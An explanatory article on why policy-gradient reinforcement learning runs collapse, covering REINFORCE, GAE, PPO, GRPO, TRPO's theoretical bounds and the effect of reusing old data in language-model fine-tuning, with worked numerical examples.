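# Policy update instability in deep reinforcement learning and language-model fine-tuning

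## How policy gradients learn from their own data

Policy update instability is the tendency of a reinforcement learning run to lose, within a few updates, performance it had already gained. It affects policy gradient methods, which let a neural network act, score the results, and adjust the network so that actions with good results become more likely. Researchers have used these methods to teach simulated robots to walk and programs to play video games, and since about 2019 to fine-tune language models. A run can improve for a long time before its true performance falls sharply and does not recover. This is called a performance collapse, a term that excludes the ordinary ups and downs of a noisy training curve.

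### The REINFORCE gradient

At each time step $t$, a reinforcement learner observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a numerical reward $r_t$. The environment then moves to a new state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat with a target of 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

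The learner tries to maximise its expected return. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on, with distant rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

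Nobody can differentiate the return directly, because it depends on an environment whose workings are usually unknown. Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992 gets round the problem. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains is

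$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy with weights $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$ is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. The symbol $\tau$ stands for a trajectory, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}$ for the average over trajectories that $\pi_\theta$ produces. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of weight change that makes action $a_t$ more likely. The factor in front of it sets the size and sign of the change, so the action becomes more likely if the return exceeded a baseline $b(s_t)$ and less likely if it fell short. A program estimates the average from a batch of trajectories, moves the weights one step along the estimate, scaled by the learning rate,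 and collects a new batch. "Plain policy gradient" means this procedure with no limit on how far the policy moves.

The formula holds for data from the current policy, at the current weights. It gives a direction of improvement at that point, but not how large a step is safe.

### Baselines, critics and GAE

Lambert names high variance as a common problem of plain policy gradients. The gradient estimate often comes from a small set of trajectories, each the outcome of many chance events, and sparse rewards make it noisier. Subtracting a baseline from the returns reduces the noise. Suppose two actions bring returns of 101 and 99. Without a baseline, both receive a strong upward push, and the small difference between them emerges only after averaging over many samples. With a baseline of 100, the pushes are +1 and −1. The subtraction does not change the expected gradient, because the action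 probabilities in a state always sum to 1 and a push of equal strength on every action therefore cancels out on average.

A natural baseline is $V(s)$, the policy's expected return from the state. A network that learns to predict $V(s)$ is called a critic, a value network or, for language models, a value model. The return minus the critic's prediction estimates the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a plain policy gradient method with a critic.

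A critic can also replace part of the return. Its prediction at a later state can stand in for rewards that have not yet arrived, which removes their noise and lets the critic's errors into the gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, made this trade adjustable. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the critic's one-step prediction error and adds up the errors from $t$ onward with shrinking weights:

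$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate is just $\delta_t$, which has low variance but is biased whenever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's later predictions cancel, and the estimate is the full observed return minus $V(s_t)$. A poor critic then adds no bias, but the estimate includes the noise in every later reward. In the 2015 experiments, the best values of $\lambda$ were between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a simulated walking biped, while $\lambda = 0$ performed poorly. For a biped learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well.

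Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance in that paper, because more samples average out noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however many samples there are. They also note that in the extreme case where the critic fits the latest batch perfectly before the policy update, every $\delta_t$ is zero and so is the estimated gradient. Their algorithm therefore updates the policy first and the critic afterwards.

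### A dataset that changes with the policy

In supervised learning, a network that learns to label photographs trains on the same dataset whatever it currently predicts. If one update goes wrong, the next batch still has correct labels, which push the weights back. A policy collects its own data, so a bad update also damages the data for the next update. Suppose a bad update leaves the thermostat with a 1% probability of turning the heater on. The next batch then consists almost entirely of cold rooms, with hardly any reward, and only about one action in a hundred could teach the policy to turn the heater on again.

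*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on sampled answers to mathematics questions, keeping only the correct ones. One version took all its answers from the initial model, while the other kept sampling from the model as it changed. They did about equally well early on, when their data hardly differed, but the version with fresh samples was clearly ahead later. Old samples therefore became less useful as the model changed, though this effect is much weaker than a collapse.

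On-policy data come from the policy that the update is about to change. Off-policy data come from any other policy, including an earlier version of the same network. A fresh batch is on-policy until the first gradient step and off-policy from then on. Collecting data is expensive, so practitioners like to take several steps on each batch, and they correct for the difference with the importance ratio:

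$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The denominator is the action's probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that chose it. An action with a probability of 10% under the old policy and 15% under the new one has a ratio of 1.5, so its advantage is multiplied by 1.5. The batch average of $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ is a surrogate objective, which uses the old policy's data to estimate how well the new policy would do. But the ratio corrects only for the choice of action in the states in the batch, and the batch has no data from states the old policy never visited. This is one reason why theoretical guarantees of improvement apply to small updates.

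The usual measure of how far the policy has moved is the KL divergence. For one state it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree. A thermostat that goes from a 50/50 choice to 60/40 has moved by about 0.02; one that goes to 90/10 has moved by about 0.51. A trust region is a limit on how far one update may move the policy by a measure of this kind. It applies to the action probabilities because a small change in a network's weights can alter its behaviour a great deal, and a large change may hardly alter it.

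### The clipped objective of PPO

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, maximises the surrogate objective under an explicit cap on the average KL divergence. The cap makes the algorithm complicated. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dropped it and changed the objective instead, so that ordinary gradient ascent suffices:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\big)\right].$$

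The clip function leaves $\rho_t$ unchanged when it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. With the paper's suggested $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

If an action has an advantage of +2 and its probability has risen from 10% to 15%, the ratio is 1.5, the unclipped product is 3.0 and the clipped product is 2.4. The minimum, 2.4, stays the same if the probability rises further, so the gradient for this action is zero and no longer raises its probability. If an action has an advantage of −2 and its probability has fallen from 10% to 5%, the ratio is 0.5, the unclipped product is −1.0 and the clipped product is −1.6. The minimum, −1.6, stays the same if the probability falls further, so the gradient is again zero and no longer lowers the probability. If this second action's probability had instead risen to 15%, the minimum would have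 been the unclipped product, −3.0, and the gradient would still have lowered its probability.

On the first gradient step with a fresh batch, every ratio equals 1, so PPO takes the same step as a plain policy gradient with the same advantages. The clip can act only on later steps, and Lambert says one to four steps per batch is common. On the first policy update for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Schulman and colleagues found that the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02, roughly that of the thermostat's move from 50/50 to 60/40. The policy can still leave the clip range, because clipping only removes the incentive to do so. Clipping therefore only approximates a trust region, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, and how well it restrains the policy in practice is an empirical question.

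### Language models as policies

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's next-token distribution. The environment deterministically appends the chosen token. The reward usually arrives once, for the complete response, and $\gamma$ is usually 1, so many implementations treat the whole response as a single action. PPO for language models, however, computes and clips the ratio token by token. The difference matters because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times more likely.

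In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a preference model, a network trained on people's comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a checker, which might compare an answer with the known solution or run tests on code. A preference model is only a proxy for what people want, so the reward can rise while the responses get worse. Many set-ups penalise the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of the model from before training. This penalty restrains total drift from the starting point, whereas a trust region restrains a single update. Lambert notes that many runs for reasoning models omit the penalty.

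Critics are awkward for language models. The critic in PPO is typically another network of about the policy's size, and it has to predict at every token a reward that arrives only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to do without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to each question, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

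Every token of response $i$ receives this same advantage, and the rest of the method follows PPO's clipped objective, with a KL penalty in the loss. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, a group of eight responses with two correct has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. DeepSeek's original experiments used 64 responses per question and one update per batch, so in theory every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. The company later used GRPO for a large released model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

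If all eight responses are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that this leaves no gradient apart from the KL term, and it stores samples with nonzero advantages until they fill a batch. Without such a fix, the policy stays where it is, or drifts back towards its starting point if there is a KL penalty. Some further cause is needed for a policy to lose skills it has already gained in training.

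### Three explanations for collapse

The claim under test is that plain policy gradients fail because their updates are too large. According to this claim, the gradient gives a reasonably good direction at the old policy, but the step changes the policy so much that the old data are no longer informative about it, and the damaged policy then collects the next batch. Schulman and colleagues warn in the PPO paper that repeated steps on the same trajectories often lead to "destructively large policy updates". If the claim is right, limiting the step should prevent collapse even when the batch size and the critic stay the same.

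Noise is an alternative explanation. With few trajectories and sparse rewards, the estimated gradient may point in almost any direction, and a run could deteriorate as random steps accumulate. If so, larger batches and better baselines should help even at the same step size. Another possible explanation is an inaccurate critic, which assigns advantages of the wrong size or even the wrong sign, so that the policy moves steadily in a bad direction. A better critic would fix this, but more data with the same critic would not. GRPO should be unaffected because it has no critic.

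More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The 2015 paper on GAE already treated them as separate problems. Schulman and colleagues used a critic to reduce noise, tuned $\lambda$ to limit the effect of the critic's bias, and put trust regions on both the policy and the critic to keep improvement steady while the data changed. The causes also have overlapping effects. A noisy gradient with a high learning rate produces a large step, and limiting the step also reduces the damage from noise and critic errors. A step limit that prevents collapse is therefore weak evidence about the cause, unless the experiment also measures gradient noise and critic error.

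## What theory says about large updates and old data

The case against large updates starts from an exact formula that relates the performance of any two policies. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* and used it to design an update rule that provably improves the policy at every step. TRPO builds on their result. Because the formula includes neither noise nor a critic, it isolates the harm caused by step size.

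### The performance difference lemma

Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. The distribution $d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$ gives the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends in each state. The performance difference lemma is

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\; a \sim \pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The new policy's gain over the old one is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states the *new* policy visits and the actions it takes there, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. This factor, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, turns the per-step average into a total.

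The proof takes the discounted sum of the terms $r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$ along a trajectory of the new policy $\pi'$, where $V^{\pi}$ is the old policy's true value. Each later value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum reduces to the return minus $V^{\pi}(s_0)$, whose average is $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$. Given the state and the action, the average of each term is $A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ by definition.

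A program cannot use the lemma directly, because it would have to run the new policy to find out which states that policy visits. The surrogate objective puts the old policy's states in their place:

$$L_{\pi}(\pi') = J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\; a \sim \pi'}\left[A^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

The importance ratio corrects for the choice of actions, so only the distribution of states is wrong.

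Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot can take a road, for a reward of 0.5, or a bridge, for a reward of 1 if it crosses carefully and 0 if it crosses carelessly. The old policy takes the bridge in 1% of runs and crosses carefully in 99% of those, so its expected reward is about 0.505. The new policy takes the bridge in 90% of runs but crosses carefully in only 10% of those. This change is plausible because only 1% of the old policy's runs provide data about crossing, and the network uses the same weights for both decisions.

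At the fork, the new policy's expected advantage is +0.436, because the bridge is the better route for a robot that crosses it as the old policy did. On the bridge, the expected advantage is −0.89. The surrogate weights this loss by the old policy's 1% of visits and predicts an expected reward of 0.505 + 0.436 − 0.009 = 0.93. The lemma weights it by the new policy's 90% and gives the true value, 0.505 + 0.436 − 0.801 = 0.14. Every advantage in this calculation is exact, so the fall in expected reward from 0.505 to 0.14 is not due to sampling noise or critic error.

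The surrogate's error is the change in visits to the bridge, 0.89, times the expected advantage there, −0.89. Both factors are zero at the old policy, where visits have not changed and advantages average to zero, and both grow in proportion to the step. Their product therefore grows with the square of the step, while the gain at the fork grows only in proportion to it, so the surrogate and the true return have the same slope at the old policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that a small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the return, but that the matching slopes do not determine how small the step must be.

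### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford answered the question of size by mixing policies. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, first finds a candidate $\pi'$ that looks better on the old policy's states. It then moves only part of the way:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

In each state, the agent follows the candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise. When the candidate is the robot's new policy, the expected reward is $0.505 + 0.427\alpha - 0.792\alpha^2$. The surrogate's prediction omits the $\alpha^2$ term.

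| Share of the candidate, α | Surrogate's prediction | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

Every row uses the same update direction, and only the step size differs. The reward peaks about a quarter of the way to the candidate. Beyond 54% of the way, the reward is lower than before the update, although the surrogate keeps rising throughout.

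In general nobody knows the true curve, but Kakade and Langford proved a lower limit for it:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is the candidate's expected advantage averaged over the old policy's states, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of its expected advantage in any single state. The second term allows for the worst case, in which the mixture leads the agent to exactly those states where the candidate does the most damage. At $\gamma = 0.99$, if $\mathbb{A}$ is a tenth of $\varepsilon$, the bound guarantees an improvement only for $\alpha$ below about 0.05%, or one action in 2,000 from the candidate. Kakade and Langford say that a two-state example can be built in which the bound is exact, so no proof could give a better bound that holds for every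 problem.

In practice, the method also needs a candidate whose average advantage is positive. Its guarantee applies to performance from a chosen distribution of starting states, so the program must be able to restart the agent in those states. After many updates, a mixture of networks becomes awkward to store and run. *Safe Policy Iteration* relies on the same reasoning as the original method. Similar policies visit similar states, so one policy's action values predict the other's performance well. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), neither conservative policy iteration nor its safe extension yet has a version that works with function approximators such as neural networks and keeps the improvement guarantee at every step.

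### The natural gradient

Updating a neural network changes its weights instead of mixing action probabilities, and how much a given step changes the policy depends on the starting weights. Consider a policy with two actions and a single weight, the logit $\theta$, which gives the first action a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A step of 2 raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.88 if $\theta$ starts at 0, but only from 0.9975 to 0.9997 if $\theta$ starts at 6. The KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.43 in the first case and 0.003 in the second.

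Plain gradient ascent treats the two steps as equally long. Schulman and colleagues make this explicit by writing it as the solution to a constrained problem: maximise the estimated gain, assuming it is linear in the weights, subject to a limit on the squared change in the weights. Replace that limit with one on the KL divergence, approximated by a quadratic, and the solution becomes the natural gradient of Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*:

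$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \beta\, F(\theta)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

The number $\beta$ is a step size. The Fisher information matrix $F(\theta)$ measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to each combination of weight changes, averaged over the states the policy visits. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$. In the two-action policy, $F$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first action's probability. This equals 0.25 at $\theta = 0$ and about 0.0025 at $\theta = 6$, so a step with the same small KL divergence can be about ten times as long at $\theta = 6$.

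Kakade tested the natural gradient on a one-dimensional control problem, rescaling the policy's two parameters to change their units without changing the set of available policies. The plain gradient's learning curve depended heavily on the units, and the natural gradient reached similar performance about a thousand times faster.

Kakade also tried Tetris, where greedy policy iteration had earlier improved a lot and then lost most of its performance. This method switches entirely to the action with the highest estimated value, like $\alpha = 1$ in the robot example. The natural gradient improved slightly more slowly than the greedy method but did not degrade. The plain gradient did poorly, but on a board of half the height it eventually matched the natural gradient's score, so its problem in Tetris was slowness. Kakade had no explanation for why the greedy method collapsed, and the experiment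 did not separate the effect of large greedy steps from that of errors in the value estimates.

The natural gradient does not make a long step safe either. For a common class of policies, Kakade proved that an extremely long natural step ends in the greedy policy for the estimated action values, and he notes that choosing greedy actions does not in general improve a policy. The Fisher matrix corrects the direction and relative scale of the changes, but the step size $\beta$ still has to be chosen. A fixed $\beta$ does not keep the KL divergence constant, because the size of the gradient varies between updates.

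### Overshoot and loss of signal

The two-action policy also shows why instability is hard to separate from lack of signal. Suppose the first action earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. A network shares weights between states, so a step that suits other states can push $\theta$ far in the wrong direction for this one, say to $-8$. The first action then has a probability of 0.034%, and the chance that it appears at least once in a batch of 1,000 samples is 28%. In the other 72% of batches, every reward is zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero.

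Even with exact gradients, recovery is slow. The slope of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$, which has fallen from 0.25 at $\theta = 0$ to 0.00034. At a learning rate of 1, raising the probability back to 0.50 takes about 3,000 updates, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.88 takes about 11. The exact natural gradient would need eight updates, since dividing by $F$ cancels the small slope. But a program has to estimate this gradient from samples, and most batches contain no good action to learn from.

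Here the overshoot comes first and causes the missing signal. The gradient measured after a collapse would be almost zero whatever the cause, so evidence about the cause has to come from the updates just before the collapse.

The learning signal can also vanish without any overshoot, a problem Kakade and Langford raised with policy gradients. Their example has two states, $i$ and $j$. Staying in $i$ gives a reward of 1 per step and staying in $j$ gives 2, so the best policy goes to $j$ and stays there. The initial policy spends 80% of its time in $i$. The gradient weights learning in each state by how often the policy visits it, so the policy learns to stay in $i$ faster than it learns to stay in $j$. That reduces visits to $j$ and slows learning there further. In a simulation with exact gradients and infinitesimal steps, the share of time in $j$ fell from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$, and the average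 reward stayed near 1 for a very long time. On the same problem, Kakade found that the natural gradient cut the time to reach the optimal policy by a factor of $10^7$.

Kakade and Langford give a second example, a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that chooses at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to first reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

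These examples rule out the strongest version of the claim under test, because plain policy gradients can fail for lack of signal alone, even with arbitrarily small steps. But in these failures, performance only stalls. In the two-state problem, the average reward never falls, because following the exact gradient with infinitesimal steps cannot reduce it. A run that loses performance it had gained needs a different explanation, such as too large a step or a wrong update direction.

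### The TRPO bound

Conservative policy iteration guarantees improvement only for mixtures. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee in 2015 to any pair of stochastic policies, which includes neural networks before and after an update:

$$J(\pi') \;\ge\; L_{\pi}(\pi') - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

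In this bound, $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The penalty uses the KL divergence in the state where the policy changed most. The right-hand side equals $J(\pi)$ when the policy does not change, so its maximum is at least $J(\pi)$. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update therefore never lowers the true return, provided it knows the advantages exactly.

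One of their two proofs runs the old and new policies side by side with shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest probability, over all states, that the two policies choose different actions. Both policies are in the same state until they first disagree, and the surrogate accounts correctly for that first disagreement. An error can arise only if they disagree again. In the bridge example, the first disagreement is the decision to cross and the second is the careless crossing. The chance of two disagreements grows as $\alpha^2$, which is never more than the largest KL divergence.

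The difficulty is that the constant $C$ is large. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards are between 0 and 1, so that no return can exceed 100, and the largest advantage is 1. Then $C$ is 39,600, and an update with a KL divergence of 0.05 has a penalty of 1,980. The bound guarantees only that the new return is no more than 1,980 below the surrogate's prediction, which is true of any policy. To bring the penalty under 1, the KL divergence must be below 0.000025, which is roughly the divergence when a thermostat's chance of heating changes from 50% to 50.4%.

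One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up advantages over the steps that matter, about 100 of them at $\gamma = 0.99$. The other arises because small changes in behaviour accumulate into a large change in the states visited. A textbook lemma quoted in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (Sandhu and Parr, 2026) bounds this second effect. If the probability that two policies disagree is at most $\delta(1-\gamma)$ in every state, their distributions over states and actions differ by at most $\delta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a disagreement rate of 0.1% can therefore shift up to 10% of the visits, and at a rate of 1% the lemma no longer rules out a complete change in the states and actions visited.

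Schulman and colleagues knew that the theoretical penalty leads to "prohibitively small steps". TRPO replaces the penalty with a cap on the KL divergence. The cap applies to the average over states because capping the maximum would impose a constraint at every state. The algorithm also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. Their experiments used a cap of 0.01, but under the assumptions above, a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state still has a penalty of 396.

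Later bounds have narrowed this gap without closing it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a version that uses the average divergence over the old policy's states, which a program can estimate from its batch. They also showed that a capped update can lower the return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the cap and $\varepsilon'$ is the largest absolute value, in any state, of the new policy's expected advantage. This gives the practical form of TRPO some theoretical backing, but as a limit on the damage, with no promise of improvement. If the KL divergence is 0.05 in every state and no advantage exceeds 1, then $\varepsilon'$ is at most 0.32 and the limit is about 990, half the earlier penalty and still ten times the largest possible return. Achiam and colleagues themselves describe the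 penalties as steep for discount factors close to 1.

Sandhu and Parr propose gathering data from the next policy instead of limiting the step. They calculate that guaranteed improvement at $\gamma = 0.99$ requires the old and new policies to disagree on fewer than one action in 400 in every state. They put the average KL divergence of TRPO and PPO updates in practice at about 0.05, which is at least 20 times too large for a guarantee. Their own bound adds a term for the critic's error, which makes the condition harder to meet.

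Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, take the mismatch as a reason to doubt that trust regions explain TRPO's success. TRPO maximises a linear approximation of the surrogate inside its trust region, so the solution always lies on the boundary. TRPO therefore tries the largest step allowed, whereas they read the theory as favouring the smallest. They add that in some control problems the return may vary so jaggedly with the weights that it has no gradient.

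The first objection is half right. For short steps, the surrogate's gain grows in proportion to the change in the policy, while the penalty grows with the square of that change. The step with the largest guaranteed improvement is therefore larger than zero, as in the robot's table, so the bound does not recommend the smallest possible step. But that step is far shorter than the steps TRPO takes, and Wang and colleagues are right that the theorem does not justify them.

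The bound is even weaker for language models. With $\gamma = 1$ the constant $C$ is infinite, so the bound has to be rederived for responses of a fixed length $T$. The penalty is then about $2T^2\varepsilon$ times the largest KL divergence per token. For 1,000 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1 and a largest advantage of 1, the bound is informative only if that divergence is below 0.0000005. The theorem is still a standard starting point. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), for example, uses a discounted version to frame the training of language-model agents.

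This worst-case bound is too loose to show whether a step is safe or dangerous. In the worst case, the new policy heads straight for the states where it now does the most harm, but most updates probably don't cause this. The theory does show how an update in the right direction can ruin a policy, and that the possible harm grows faster than the expected gain as steps get larger and tasks get longer. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens at the step sizes people use.

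### Small changes in long tasks

When a single mistake makes the whole task fail, a small drop in the reliability of each step can greatly reduce success on long tasks. Suppose a task needs 100 correct steps in a row, and the policy gets each step right with probability 0.99. It succeeds 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. If an update lowers the reliability of each step to 0.97, the success rate falls to 5%. At 0.95 it is 0.6%, and at 0.90 about three attempts in 100,000 succeed. At that last rate, a batch of 1,000 attempts has only a 3% chance of containing a success, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

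An update that lowers the chance of a correct step from 0.99 to 0.97 produces a KL divergence of 0.0092. TRPO's cap of 0.01 would therefore allow it, although it destroys most of the policy's performance. Such a cap limits how far an update can move the policy, but the resulting loss in performance depends on the task.

The step's length also cannot explain the fall from 37% to 5% on its own. With accurate advantages, the surrogate predicts a drop of 74 percentage points, which is more than the policy has to lose, so an optimiser that follows it would raise the reliability instead. The update must have gone the wrong way because of noise, a poor critic, or a trade-off with other tasks that share the same weights. In long tasks, a modest error in direction is enough to cause such a fall. The example therefore supports the rival explanations as much as the claim under test.

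The calculation assumes that mistakes cannot be repaired. But a walking robot may recover from a stumble, and a language model may correct a wrong step in its reasoning. In those cases, the loss would be smaller than the formula predicts.

### Effective sample size and old data

The discussion so far has assumed that the policy collects new data after each step. When it reuses old data instead, importance ratios weight the samples, and the more unequal the weights are, the smaller the effective sample size.

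A short derivation gives the exact relation. Take $N$ independent samples whose values all have variance $\sigma^2$, and average them with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that do not depend on the values. The weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $n$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

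Four equally weighted samples have an effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ of 4. If their weights are 9, 1, 1 and 1, it drops to 144/84, or about 1.7, because the first sample dominates. Importance weights average 1, so for a large batch of $N$ samples the usable fraction $n_{\text{eff}}/N$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$.

Now let each sample be a response of $T$ tokens. The exact weight for the whole response is the product of its token ratios, $W = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T$. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$. For the weights to average 1, the mean of each logarithm must be $-s^2/2$. Then $\log W$ has mean $-Ts^2/2$ and variance $Ts^2$, and the formula for the second moment of a log-normal variable gives

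$$\mathbb{E}[W^2] = e^{-Ts^2 + 2Ts^2} = e^{Ts^2}, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{N} \approx e^{-Ts^2}.$$

With $s = 0.05$, a typical token has become about 5% more or less likely. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the usable fraction is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. Doubling $s$ to 0.1 reduces it to $e^{-10}$, or 0.005%, so about 22,000 responses are worth one fresh one. The average weight is still 1, but the median is 0.007. Nearly all the responses contribute almost nothing to the average, and a few very rare ones contribute most of it. A batch of ordinary size usually won't contain those rare responses, so the estimate will be badly off and nothing in the batch will reveal it.

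The corresponding KL divergence per token is $s^2/2$, which is 0.005 for $s = 0.1$, or half of TRPO's cap. So a small change at each token can make whole-response weights useless. Real log-ratios are neither independent nor Gaussian. If those within a response are positively correlated, the variance of their sum grows faster than $Ts^2$ and the weights degrade further. Kakade and Langford had already ruled out importance sampling as a remedy in their 50-state chain, because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

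The usual solution is to weight each token by its own ratio alone, as TRPO does for single actions and PPO does for tokens. The usable fraction is then $e^{-s^2}$, which is 99% even at $s = 0.1$. However, this introduces bias. By the performance difference lemma, the exact weight for token $t$ is $\rho_1 \cdots \rho_t$. The last factor corrects for the choice of the token itself, and the earlier ones correct for how often the new policy would have reached that point in the text. A per-token weight drops the earlier factors, so it uses the old policy's states in place of the new policy's, as the surrogate objective does.

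Keeping the product of probability ratios up to each token removes the bias, but the usable fraction then shrinks along the response. At $s = 0.05$, it falls from 78% at token 100 to 8% at token 1,000. The estimate is therefore least reliable at the end of a long response, where a model usually states its answer.

Reusing old data means accepting either variance or bias. Researchers can calculate the variance from the importance weights and reduce it with more samples. They can't observe the bias in the old data, and more samples don't reduce it. The theory limits the bias only through the worst-case penalty, which is about 2,500 at $s = 0.05$ and 1,000 tokens, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Both the variance and the bias shrink when the policy changes less between collecting the data and using them.

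The variance also makes it harder to tell whether large updates or noise caused the instability. A batch that gave a clear gradient when fresh can give a very noisy one after the policy has moved, with the same number of samples and the same rewards. High gradient noise in a run that reuses data may therefore result from large updates. In a run that takes a single step on each fresh batch, every importance weight is 1, so any noise must come from the sampling itself.

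## Measurements of gradients and reward landscapes

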